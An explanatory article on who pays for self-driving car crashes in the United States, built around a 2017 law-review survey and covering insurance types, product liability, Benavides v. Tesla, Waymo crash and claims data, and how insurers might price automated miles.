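# Insurance and compensation for self-driving car crashes in the 2017 survey by Daniel Crane, Kyle Logue and Bryce Pilz

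## The survey, and how car crashes are insured in the United States

In the United States private insurers pay most of the cost of car crashes, under rules that assume a driver made a mistake. Those rules fit self-driving cars badly, because the person in the seat may have done nothing. *A Survey of Legal Issues Arising from the Deployment of Autonomous and Connected Vehicles*, by Daniel Crane, Kyle Logue and Bryce Pilz (2017) of the University of Michigan Law School faculty, is a law review article of some 130 pages. It also covers safety regulation, contracts between carmakers and their suppliers, cybersecurity, lawsuits over defective products and ways to pay for new infrastructure. The discussion of car insurance takes up about three pages, 256 to 259, and two paragraphs at the start of the next part add a little on how a new system for compensating victims might look.

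The university's Mobility Transformation Center, which worked with industry on new vehicle technology, funded the survey. The center's "leadership circle" had seventeen partner companies, including Ford, General Motors, Toyota, Honda, the parts maker Bosch and one big car insurer, State Farm. Crane, Logue and Pilz acknowledge that they learned a lot from talking to the center's member companies. Carmakers and insurers both have a large financial stake in who pays when a self-driving car crashes. The funding did not obviously bias the forecasts, since one of them is that the car industry will end up paying a larger share of the costs.

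Crane, Logue and Pilz circulated a draft, discussed it at a conference at the law school on 15 April 2016, and revised it in response to comments. A working-paper version, Crane, Logue and Pilz (2016), came out before the law review printed the text in spring 2017. The opening pages therefore describe the industry of early 2016, when Google's test cars had covered 1.4 million miles and Tesla had released its Autopilot feature only in October 2015.

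Crane works on antitrust, contracts and regulation, according to the University of Michigan Law School's profile *Daniel Crane*. Logue is the insurance specialist. He studies torts (the law of civil wrongs, such as negligence), tax and insurance, and co-wrote one of the leading casebooks on insurance law, according to the Federalist Society's profile *Kyle Logue*. All three signed the whole survey without indicating who wrote which part, so the insurance pages and their forecasts should be credited to all three rather than to Logue alone.

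Crane, Logue and Pilz took their vocabulary from a scale that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, published in 2013. At Level 0 the human does all the driving. A Level 1 car has single automated functions such as adaptive cruise control, and a Level 2 car combines several, as Tesla's Autopilot did. At Level 3 the car does all the driving in certain conditions, but a human must be ready to take over when those conditions end. At Level 4 the car drives the entire trip. The survey uses "autonomous vehicle" for a car at Level 3 or 4. The Society of Automotive Engineers has its own scale, which runs up to Level 5, and the same level number may have a different meaning there. A "connected vehicle" is a car that exchanges safety messages by radio with other cars or with roadside equipment, whether or not a human is driving.

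### Who pays after a crash today

An American car insurance policy can include several kinds of coverage. To see what each one does, suppose Ann runs a red light and hits Ben's car. Ben breaks a leg, and both cars need repairs.

Ann's driver liability insurance pays for the harm she does to other people. Its bodily injury coverage applies to Ben's leg, and its property damage coverage applies to his car. NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, also gives fences and trees as examples of property covered. If Ann had driven off or had no liability insurance, Ben could claim on the uninsured motorist coverage in his own policy.

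Liability insurance does not pay for damage to Ann's own car. Collision cover pays for crash damage to the policyholder's car, whoever caused the crash, and comprehensive cover pays for damage from other causes, such as theft. Both usually come with a deductible, a set amount that the owner pays before the insurer pays anything. State law requires neither, but the Mississippi Insurance Department's *A Consumer's Quick Guide to Auto Insurance* explains that most lenders require insurance to protect their stake in a car bought on credit.

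The last kind is personal injury protection, or PIP. It pays for injuries to the insured driver and to other people in the car, regardless of who was at fault, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Personal injury protection coverage* (2025). The benefits vary by state but typically include medical bills, lost wages and funeral costs, as set out in NAIC's *Does your vehicle have the right protection?*

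Collision, comprehensive and PIP are first-party insurance, which covers the policyholder's own losses. Driver liability insurance covers other people's losses, and it pays only if the insured driver is legally responsible for them. Much of the effect of self-driving cars on insurance depends on this difference.

It also distinguishes the two systems that American states use. In a fault-based state, Ben claims against Ann, by suing her if necessary, and her liability insurer pays. The outcome depends on how blame is divided. If Ben was speeding when Ann hit him, he and his own insurer may bear some of the loss. In an auto no-fault state, Ben's own PIP cover pays for his leg injury without anyone having to establish who caused the crash, and in exchange state law sharply limits his ability to sue Ann. Crane and colleagues describe no-fault as a system in which drivers claim on their own policies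 for car repairs as well as injuries, while NAIC describes it in terms of injury claims only.

About a dozen states have no-fault systems. As of August 2025, the trade publication PropertyCasualty360 (2025) listed Florida, Hawaii, Kansas, Kentucky, Massachusetts, Michigan, Minnesota, New Jersey, New York, North Dakota, Pennsylvania and Utah, plus Puerto Rico. Earlier that year, Florida legislators had tried to repeal no-fault to lower premiums, but both bills failed, and the state kept its minimum of $10,000 in PIP cover. Michigan, where Crane, Logue and Pilz work, is a no-fault state, but California, Texas and Washington, where Google was testing its cars in 2016, are not. A forecast about PIP premiums therefore matters mainly in the no-fault states.

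Insurance does not cover every loss under either system. All states require drivers to be able to pay some minimum amount for a crash, and most people meet the requirement by buying liability or PIP insurance. But the liability minimum is often less than the harm, as Crane and colleagues note in a footnote, and most states leave first-party coverage optional. If Ann carries only the minimum and Ben's hospital bill exceeds it, Ben may have to pay the difference himself.

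### When the manufacturer pays

In another version of the story, Ann braked in good time but her brakes failed. Product liability law makes the seller of a product responsible for harm that a defect in it causes, and a successful claim moves the loss from the drivers and their insurers to the manufacturer. The manufacturer may have product liability insurance, which pays such claims, or it may self-insure, which means paying them out of its own funds.

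Either way, Crane and colleagues argue, people who buy cars end up paying most of the cost. For example, a hypothetical carmaker might sell a million cars a year and expect them to produce $50 million in defect claims, or $50 a car. If the company self-insures, it can recover the money by adding close to $50 to the price of each car. If it buys insurance, the insurer pays the claims at first but over time raises the premium to cover them and its own running costs. The carmaker then raises its prices to cover the premium. Crane and colleagues write "most" rather than "all", presumably because competition stops a company from passing on every dollar.

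Moving crash costs from drivers' insurers to manufacturers changes who handles the claim, but car owners still pay most of the cost, through the purchase price instead of an annual premium. The way the cost is divided among owners changes more, because an insurer can charge a reckless driver more than a careful one, while both pay the same sticker price for a car.

### The driver-error figure

Claims against manufacturers are rare at present. Crane, Logue and Pilz explain this with two figures that they describe as commonly cited: driver error accounts for 90 percent of crashes, and a defective car is the sole cause of only 2 percent. They infer that in the vast majority of crashes, one of the drivers and that driver's insurer bear the loss, and the manufacturer bears none of it. Gordon Anderson, Austin Brown and Hannah Safford observe in *Reshaping Liability and Insurance Rules for Automated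 Vehicles* that the American system and the legal theory behind it assume that human error causes crashes.

The survey's footnote cites a two-page statistical summary, NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015). Between July 2005 and December 2007, investigators went to the scenes of crashes involving cars and other light vehicles. NHTSA weighted a sample of 5,470 of these crashes to represent about 2.19 million nationwide. For each crash, the investigator normally chose one "critical reason", meaning the last failure in the chain of events leading to the collision.

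| Critical reason assigned to | Estimated crashes | Share (95% confidence limits) |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 2,046,000 | 94% (±2.2) |
| Vehicle | 44,000 | 2% (±0.7) |
| Environment, such as a slick road | 52,000 | 2% (±1.3) |
| Unknown | 47,000 | 2% (±1.4) |

The figure for drivers is thus 94 percent, not 90, but that difference matters less than what the figure measures. NHTSA warns readers not to treat the critical reason as the cause of the crash, or as a finding that the driver, the car or the road was at fault. Suppose a driver looks down at a phone while the car ahead brakes, and worn brake pads then add a few yards to the stopping distance. An investigator who could record only one critical reason might well choose inattention and leave out the brake pads, whereas a court could consider both. The NHTSA document also doesn't support the survey's word "solely", because a method that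 normally allows one reason per crash cannot separate crashes caused by a defect alone from those in which a defect was one of several factors.

The 2 percent for vehicles is the less reliable of the two numbers, because the investigators did not inspect the vehicles in detail. They mostly looked at them from the outside, so they found the kinds of problems that are visible that way. Tires and wheels made up about 35 percent of the vehicle-related reasons and brakes 22 percent, while steering, suspension, transmission and engine together came to 3 percent. NHTSA concedes that the results may not represent internal problems. An inspection from the outside would miss a software fault, which is probably the defect that matters most in a self-driving car.

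NHTSA also sorted the driver errors by type. About 41 percent were failures to notice something, because the driver was distracted or didn't look carefully. Another 33 percent were bad decisions, such as driving too fast for the conditions or misjudging a gap, and 11 percent were poor execution, such as overcorrecting. A further 7 percent were mostly cases of drivers falling asleep. Self-driving software would avoid the errors caused by sleep but could still make others, such as misjudging a gap.

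Crane, Logue and Pilz's starting point still holds, because it requires only that manufacturers currently pay for a small part of crash losses. That would be true even if defects played a role in several times as many crashes as the 2 percent figure suggests. The 94 percent figure supports little beyond that. It does not show that drivers were legally at fault in 94 percent of crashes, and it is not an estimate of how many crashes would disappear if computers did the driving.

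### What the survey predicts

Crane and colleagues expect existing insurance and tort law to govern crashes in the short and medium term, and they think a wholly new compensation scheme unlikely "anytime soon". As cars take over more of the driving, they make these forecasts:

- Premiums for driver liability insurance and for PIP will most likely fall.
- The effect on collision and comprehensive cover is less clear, because crashes may become rarer while each repair becomes more expensive.
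- Manufacturers of autonomous vehicles may pay higher premiums for product liability insurance.
- The industry and its insurers will bear a larger share of crash losses than they do now, under existing tort law or under any new scheme.
- Private insurers, backed by reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers against very large losses), can cover the new product liability risks in the long run without government subsidy, though they may at first find it hard to price crashes that involve many cars at once.
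- Crashes caused by hackers are perhaps the hardest risk to price, partly because such attacks are hard to predict and partly because nobody yet knows whether courts would hold the manufacturer responsible.

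## Working out who pays for a crash

Suppose that Ben's broken leg costs $50,000 in medical bills and that he loses $10,000 in pay while it heals. This total excludes repairs to his car and any payment for pain and suffering. Who pays the $60,000, and how much of it Ben bears himself, depends on which state's system applies, who or what was driving the car that hit him, whether he can prove a defect in it, and how much insurance everyone has.

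### A careless human driver

In a fault-based state, if Ann drove carelessly and carries $25,000 of bodily injury coverage, her insurer pays $25,000 and Ben is $35,000 short. He can sue Ann for the rest, though a driver who buys a small policy may not have $35,000. His health insurance may pay some of the medical bills. He may also have bought underinsured motorist coverage, which pays when the other driver's policy is too small. If Ann can't pay and he has neither kind of insurance, he bears the $35,000 loss himself.

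In a no-fault state, if Ben has $50,000 of PIP, his insurer pays $50,000 and he is $10,000 short. He does better than in the fault-based state, but only because of the numbers in this example. With Florida's minimum of $10,000 in PIP, he would be $50,000 short. He could still sue Ann for those unpaid bills and lost wages, because Florida's no-fault statute restricts claims for pain and suffering and for losses that PIP covers, but not claims for medical costs and lost income beyond the PIP benefits.

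PIP pays whether Ann or a computer was driving, so in a no-fault state Ben gets much of his money before anyone has to work out whether the technology caused the crash. In a fault-based state, the cause matters for all of it.

### A driverless car at fault

If the car that hit Ben could drive itself, someone has to find out whether it was doing so at the time. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's rules for cars that have moved beyond testing, describes a recorder that stores the status of the car's automated sensors for the 30 seconds before a collision. If the software was driving, the owner may have done nothing wrong. In that case, the owner has no liability for the insurer to cover, and Ben has to seek compensation from the manufacturer.

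Ben would usually bring a product liability claim. According to Crane and colleagues, he would have to prove that the car was defective, that the defect caused his losses, and what those losses were.

A defect can lie in how the company built or designed the car, or in what it told people about the risks. A sensor that left the factory with a loose connection is a manufacturing defect. A software fault will more often be a design defect, since every car of the same model may run the same code. To decide whether a design is defective, most courts ask whether a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks. Ben's lawyers might argue that a second sensor, or a rule that made the car brake earlier, would have prevented the crash at a sensible cost. Courts in some states ask instead whether the car was as safe as consumers would expect, and some combine the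 two tests.

To prove causation, Ben has to show that his loss would not have happened without the defect and that it was a reasonably foreseeable result of the defect. He could win even if the defect didn't cause the collision, by showing that it made his injuries worse, for example because a badly designed seat gave way.

The third element is harm. Besides his $60,000, Ben could claim for pain and suffering, and in most states he could ask for punitive damages if the company had acted recklessly or worse. The manufacturer can argue that he was partly to blame. If a jury put his share of the blame at 20 percent, the $60,000 would fall to $48,000 in most states. In a few states, his own fault could defeat the claim entirely.

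Proving the defect is the hard part. Several people told Crane and colleagues that fault is much harder to determine from lines of code than from broken mechanical parts. Very little case law held software developers responsible for physical injuries. A lawsuit that needs expert witnesses on driving software could cost more than the $60,000 at stake. The difficulty of proof can also hurt defendants, because a carmaker, a sensor supplier and a software company may each be unable to prove that one of the others was solely to blame.

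Ben could also lose because the software had no defect. The car could have hit him even if its software was as good as any that a company could reasonably have designed. Robertson (2024), in *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, lists "harm without defect" among the gaps in current law that can leave the injured person to pay.

Ben might avoid these problems if the car were a robotaxi. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, runs its robotaxis as well as supplying their software, so it takes the driver's place. If a Waymo car ran a red light and hit Ben, he could argue that running the light was negligent, as he would against Ann, and he might not need to propose a better design for the software. If he won, Waymo or its insurer would pay the $60,000. The same argument might not work for a family-owned self-driving car. Crane and colleagues observe that people who sue carmakers rarely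 win on negligence without also winning on product liability.

It is hard to tell from Waymo's early claims how such a case would end. Waymo (2024) announced a study of its liability insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re. According to a passage from Waymo that Human Progress reproduces, there were nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles, and both injury claims were still open.

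### A driver supervising the software

Most of the automation on the road still needs a human to watch it, and carmakers have argued that the human is therefore fully responsible. Robertson thinks they are probably wrong about current law. Companies have encouraged drivers to trust these systems, and a driver who trusts one may not be able to take back control in time. Robertson expects that the carmaker will often bear the main liability, perhaps reduced by the driver's share of the fault.

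In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the best-known test of that view, the jury divided responsibility but put most of it on the driver. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot through Key Largo, Florida. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour while bending down to look for a dropped phone. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, as they stood beside their parked SUV.

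In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, a 2026 newsletter essay, puts the total compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.5 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The widely reported figure of $243 million covers only what Tesla owes. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, which add up to roughly Tesla's share of the compensatory damages.

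Under the same split, the supervising driver would owe Ben $40,200 and the carmaker would owe him $19,800. If the driver had $25,000 of insurance and each defendant owed only its own share, Ben would collect $44,800 from the driver's insurer and the carmaker, and would have to pursue the driver personally for the other $15,200. Under joint and several liability, he could instead collect the full $60,000 from the carmaker, which would then have to seek the driver's share from the driver. States differ on which rule applies, and the rule may matter more to a victim than the jury's percentages.

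In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set aside the verdict, and Tesla appealed. Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July. The Washington Legal Foundation stressed in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court applied that limit to Tesla's own share of compensatory damages, the $200 million punitive award would fall to about $128 million.

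The objection with the widest consequences is to what the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) describes as a new duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". The dispute is over how far a court may go in treating a feature that other carmakers don't use as a reasonable alternative design. A national association of property and casualty insurers also signed the brief, according to the cover of *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit*. A verdict against a carmaker can spare a driver's insurer, but insurers also sell product liability cover. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

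Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the car was not an autonomous vehicle as the survey defines the term. The verdict is good evidence that a jury will split the blame when a human is supposed to be watching, but much weaker evidence about cars with nobody at the wheel.

### A crash caused by a hacker

Suppose that a hacker takes control of a car and steers it into Ben. The hacker is plainly responsible, but Ben may never learn who it was, and the hacker may have no money even if caught. The car's owner has probably done nothing wrong. The remaining question is whether Ben can recover from a manufacturer that left the car easy to hack.

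Courts tend to dismiss lawsuits over stolen data because nobody has yet misused the data, or because the plaintiffs lost only money. Neither defense would help the company here, because Ben has already suffered a physical injury, a broken leg.

The company could still rely on the "superseding cause" rule. When someone's carelessness makes a crime possible, courts often treat the crime as the legal cause of the harm and hold only the criminal responsible. Crane and colleagues describe courts doing this even when the careless party could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the crime. Elsewhere they cite the law professor Michael Scott for an exception when the crime was "highly foreseeable". Together, the two passages suggest that ordinary foreseeability may not be enough for Ben.

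Some precedents favor the company. In the September 11 litigation, a federal court found that an airline which had helped with security screening could not reasonably have foreseen an attack using another airline's planes. But Scott points out that websites publish software vulnerabilities, so a seller arguably knows, or should know, about the flaws in its product and the injuries they could cause. Commentators have also suggested that providers of key infrastructure may owe a stronger duty to guard against attacks, and a network of connected vehicles might count as infrastructure. Crane and colleagues call the law unsettled, which seems right given these arguments. A carmaker that ignored a published flaw for a year would be in a much worse position than one hit by an attack nobody had seen before.

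If the court holds only the hacker responsible, Ben has to rely on his own insurance. With $50,000 of PIP, he is $10,000 short. In a fault-based state, he could be short the full $60,000, minus whatever his health insurer pays. If the court holds the manufacturer responsible, the manufacturer or its insurer pays the $60,000.

The SAFETY Act of 2002, a federal law, might change the outcome for some products. It limits the liability of sellers of anti-terrorism technology that the Department of Homeland Security has approved, and it rules out punitive damages against them. Crane and colleagues think it would presumably cover many attacks on a vehicle network. But the company would need the department's approval, and the attack would have to meet the law's definition of terrorism.

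### A larger share of fewer crashes

Crane and colleagues expect the industry's share of crash losses to grow as human error causes fewer crashes. They add that this does not necessarily mean more product liability suits or a higher success rate for plaintiffs.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that there are 1,000 crashes today and the vehicle is responsible for 20 of them, or 2 percent. Later its share rises to 30 percent. If total crashes have fallen to 300, the vehicle is responsible for 90, four and a half times as many as before. If they have fallen to 50, it is responsible for only 15.

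The break-even point is about 67 crashes, because 30 percent of 67 is 20. In this example, total crashes would have to fall by more than 93 percent before manufacturers were responsible for fewer of them than today. Crane and colleagues are right that a larger share need not mean more claims, but with a smaller safety improvement than this, manufacturers should expect to be responsible for more crashes than they are now. How many of those crashes lead to successful claims depends on the problems of proof that Ben faced.

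### Promises to accept liability

A company can spare victims much of this by agreeing in advance to pay. In October 2015, Volvo, Google and Mercedes all said publicly they were willing to accept fault for crashes involving their autonomous vehicles. Volvo's president made the broadest promise, to accept "full liability" whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode, though Volvo had no such car on sale at the time.

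Google's promise has held up best. It faced a small test in February 2016, when one of Google's cars hit a bus at low speed. News reports called this possibly the first crash that was a self-driving car's fault. According to Changing Lanes, Waymo is now the legal operator in every market where it runs, and it keeps responsibility for the driving software even in Austin and Atlanta, where Uber manages the fleet. The essay says this is why Waymo has never lost a verdict like the one in *Benavides*. That may be part of the reason, but Waymo's cars also have no supervising driver to dispute the blame with.

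In 2022, Mercedes executives told the magazine *Road & Track* that the company would accept legal responsibility for what a car did under Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system. But the safety researcher Phil Koopman pointed out the next year that Mercedes had committed itself only to liability for defects, which the law imposes anyway. Under the American subscription terms, as updated in March 2024, the customer's insurance pays first. The terms also waive subrogation, an insurer's right to recover its payment from whoever was responsible, and limit Mercedes's liability for negligence and product defects.

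Those terms may have less effect than they appear to. Crane and colleagues quote a standard legal authority, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, under which such disclaimers do not bar valid product liability claims for injuries from new products. And Ben, hit by a Mercedes he didn't own, never agreed to any terms. The waiver matters more to the owner and the owner's insurer, who could pay Ben and then be unable to get the money back.

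### California's $5 million rule

A manufacturer that accepts liability or loses in court still needs enough money to pay the claim. When the survey came out, California required companies testing autonomous vehicles to show they could pay $5 million, through insurance, a bond or a deposit with the state. A 2012 statute set that amount.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles has since adopted new rules, on April 28, 2026, which California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls the most significant update since 2018. The testing requirement in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* is still $5 million. A company can meet it with insurance, a bond or proof that it can insure itself, but can no longer put down a deposit in place of the bond. In 2014 a company paid $150 for a one-year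 permit covering 10 vehicles and 20 drivers, as Autoblog (2014) reported. The permit fee is now $3,600 for two years.

Companies that have finished testing and put cars into ordinary use must also show that they can pay. The 2026 deployment rules refer to the bond in the testing rules, which the 2024 text of *Surety Bond* in the California Code of Regulations sets at $5 million. The vehicle's owner must carry ordinary insurance as well.

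Five million dollars would cover 83 people with losses like Ben's, but it might not cover one very serious injury. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, settled with a single pedestrian for between $8 million and $12 million, according to Changing Lanes. The requirement doesn't cap what a company may owe, so a large manufacturer would have to pay the rest from its own funds or other insurance. If a small company had neither, the victim could be in the same position as Ben when Ann's $25,000 ran out.

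## Pricing the risk

To price a policy, an insurer multiplies the number of claims it expects per car by the average cost of a claim, then adds its running costs and a profit margin. If 5 in every 100 cars have a collision claim in a year, averaging $5,000 each, the expected cost is $250 a car. If automation halves the number of claims but doubles the cost of each repair, the expected cost is still $250.

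Crane and colleagues left the future of collision cover open for this reason. Personal injury protection (PIP) was easier to forecast. A broken leg costs the same to treat whatever kind of car caused it, so fewer injuries should mean lower premiums. Premiums for driver liability insurance should fall even more, because the manufacturer may have to pay when the software is to blame.

The survey omits two complications. Better driving doesn't prevent theft or hail damage, so expensive sensors could well raise the price of comprehensive cover. People who still drive themselves could also face larger liability claims. If Ann runs into a robotaxi, her property damage coverage has to pay for its sensors.

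### How often the cars crash

Waymo's claims record gives the most direct evidence on liability premiums. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) compares the company's nine property damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million miles with Swiss Re's records of human drivers, which covered more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. After matching the zip codes where Waymo operated, the researchers calculated that human drivers would have had 78 property damage claims and 26 injury claims over the same distance. Waymo's figures were 88 and 92 percent lower. The researchers also compared Waymo with recent human-driven models that had automatic braking and similar features, and found reductions of 86 and 90 percent.

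This supports the forecast that liability costs will fall, but two injury claims are too few to show by how much. A company that averages 7 claims over that distance in the long run could occasionally have just 2, though even 7 would be 73 percent below the human figure. Both injury claims were still open, so their final cost was unknown. Several of the researchers worked for Waymo. The company's good record is also weak evidence about its competitors. The study counted only liability claims, not damage to Waymo's own cars, so it doesn't show what will happen to collision cover.

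In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, counted crashes no matter who caused them. They read the crash reports that self-driving companies must file with NHTSA and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Of 736 crashes, 22 percent met that test or might have. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of the crashes that did or might have, over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent below the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas.

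Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. It was 3 percent higher in Austin, but Waymo had only two such crashes there.

Liability claims fell by more than crashes did, probably in part because other road users caused most of the crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was the main contributor, or might have been, in only 10 of the 64 crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found a similar pattern across several companies. In the more serious rear-end crashes, a driverless car hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit it from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

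Waymo's own figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 and show 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Teoh and colleagues found 81 percent fewer, but the underlying crash rates differ widely. Waymo puts the human rate at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and its own at 0.67, while Teoh and colleagues put them at 1.49 and 0.28. The periods and cities differ, and Waymo's human figure includes an allowance for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. An insurer can't set a premium from the percentage alone, because the formula requires an actual number of claims.

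### What each crash costs

If collision claims fell by 68 percent, the 5 claims per 100 cars in the first example would become 1.6. The average repair would then have to cost about $15,600, more than three times as much as before, to bring the expected cost back to $250.

Repairs on some cars could plausibly cost that much. Teoh and colleagues point out that self-driving cars often have expensive, exposed sensors, and that a very minor impact can damage them and leave the car unable to operate. Waymo estimates that in 41 percent of its reported collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile an hour. A bump like that might leave a scratch on an ordinary car that the owner ignores, but it becomes a claim if it breaks a sensor. The sensors could therefore raise the number of claims as well as the average bill.

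Towing adds to the cost. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the self-driving car needed a tow, against 159 in which the other vehicle did. Fleet operators collect any car that cannot resume driving itself, however slight the damage. The tow figures therefore exaggerate how serious the crashes were, though the operator still has to pay for the truck and do without the car. The owner of a family car with a steering wheel might avoid some of this expense by driving it home.

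In July 2026 the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, a trade group, argued that insurers did not yet have the credible data on crash frequency, severity, causes and repair costs that they needed to price automated miles differently (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). The survey's caution about collision cover still looks right.

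### Discounts and the data behind them

Crane and colleagues thought insurance discounts might encourage people to buy the new technology, but they saw a possible "chicken-and-egg problem". Insurers might not offer discounts until wide use had shown the safety benefits, and wide use might depend on the discounts. They quote the parts maker Delphi on add-on radios that would turn existing cars into connected vehicles. Such a radio does little good if few other cars have one, so Delphi thought that buyers would need an immediate saving and that the government would have to help insurers estimate it.

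Self-driving cars depend less on other cars having the same technology than the radios that connect cars do, because a self-driving car can avoid a crash even if humans are driving every other car on the road. Crane and colleagues missed this difference when they wrote that the safety benefits of autonomous vehicles would arrive only once all or many of the cars on the road were autonomous or connected. Waymo achieved its lower crash rates while humans were still driving the vast majority of other cars.

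At least one insurer has adjusted its prices before self-driving cars are in wide use. On January 22, 2026, the American company Lemonade announced a 50 percent discount on its pay-per-mile insurance for Tesla owners who use Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced driving software. The company cited fewer crashes and data from the car's computer that allow more precise pricing, according to 彭 (2026) in *美国保险公司推出“自动驾驶车辆险”，特斯拉FSD用户保费减半*, a report for the Chinese outlet Caijing. Lemonade extended the cover to Colorado in June, according to Recamara (2026) in *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado*.

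Phillips (2026) explains in *Why One Insurer Is Charging Half Price for Every Mile* that the discount applies to each mile the car drives itself. Suppose Ann pays 6 cents a mile and drives 1,000 miles a month, 700 of them with FSD on. Her bill falls from $60 to $39, a saving of 35 percent.

An insurer might charge half price for miles driven with FSD even if FSD doesn't halve the risk. Drivers may use it mainly on easy roads, and the insurer may accept losses for a while to win customers. Like Autopilot, FSD needs a human to supervise it.

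Other insurers are less interested in whether drivers use Tesla's FSD. Finland's transport agency announced in November 2026 that it had recognized the Dutch approval of FSD, which allows Finnish drivers to use it. The title of Moottori's 2026 article, *Vakuutusyhtiötä ei kiinnosta, onko sinulla Teslan uusi järjestelmä käytössä*, translates roughly as "The insurer doesn't care whether you are using Tesla's new system".

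Lack of access to crash data may now be a bigger obstacle for insurers than the number of cars, since more Teslas on the road won't help an insurer that can't see how often they crash. Kirkham and Mannes (2026) report in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* that European regulators have withheld FSD's safety data under pressure from Tesla.

### Setting a rate for a new city

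Good data from one city can mislead an insurer in another. Insurers have long used a method called credibility weighting when local data is limited, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applied it to Waymo. The data covered 648 crashes over an estimated 116 million miles in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026.

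The method blends a city's own crash rate with the rate for all the cities together:

blended rate = Z × local rate + (1 − Z) × pooled rate

Z is the credibility weight, between 0 and 1. If the local rate is 4 crashes per million miles, the pooled rate is 6 and Z is 0.46, the blended rate is about 5.1. With a Z of only 0.12, it would be about 5.8, because the insurer would mostly ignore the local record. Jang calculated these weights, with a pooled rate of 5.59:

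| City | Crashes | Million miles | Local rate | Weight (Z) | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.62 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.37 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.72 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.29 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

The weight on a city's own record equals miles ÷ (miles + K), where K is larger when city records are noisy and smaller when cities really differ. Jang's weights imply a K of about 56 million miles. A city needs that many miles before its own record counts for half of the rate, and about 500 million before it counts for 90 percent. The 500 million miles is nearly twice the distance Waymo had driven without a driver in all its cities combined by June 2026.

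For a city with no record, Jang bases the forecast on cities with similar roads, population and crash history. Boston's forecast draws mainly on San Francisco, and Denver's on Austin and Phoenix. The results are very uncertain. Miami's 95 percent range runs from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles. When Jang left out one of the four cities and tried to forecast it from the others, the similarity measure did not clearly improve predictions. Jang's simulations suggest that reliably detecting an improvement would take about twelve cities.

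The central forecasts for new cities also look too low. They range from 0.7 to 1.2 crashes per million miles, while Waymo's actual rates in the four existing cities were between 2.9 and 10.2. This is probably because Jang's formula for a new city leaves out the effect of the software version. Elsewhere in the model, that effect multiplies the crash rate by about six for the version named in nearly all the reports. Including it would raise Boston's forecast from 1.2 to about 7, close to San Francisco's actual rate.

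Even a corrected forecast would not be enough to set a premium, because Jang counted crashes regardless of fault and did not model the cost of each one. Jang's crash rate was more than ten times the rate of liability claims in the Swiss Re study.

Software updates make the insurer's task harder still. The population of human drivers changes slowly, so last year's claims are a fair guide to next year's. A company can update its driving software across a fleet in days, and Jang treats each release as a sudden change in the risk. For example, an update that makes cars brake earlier might prevent crashes with pedestrians but cause more rear-end crashes. The insurer would then have years of claims from software that no car runs anymore. Public data can't show how much any one update matters, because about 99 percent of the crash reports carry the same version label.

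### Many cars in one crash

Crane and colleagues thought self-driving cars might eventually travel in convoys called platoons. Computers react faster than people, so the cars could follow one another closely, but one failure could then cause a pileup. Manufacturers would face liability for crashes much larger than those in today's product liability claims.

This risk could be hard to price at first. An insurer that covers about 100 separate crashes a year at $50,000 each will pay fairly close to $5 million in most years. One $50 million convoy crash every ten years also averages $5 million a year, but the insurer might collect premiums for nine years without a claim and then lose ten years' worth at once. It would also need decades of experience to learn whether such crashes happen every ten years or every five.

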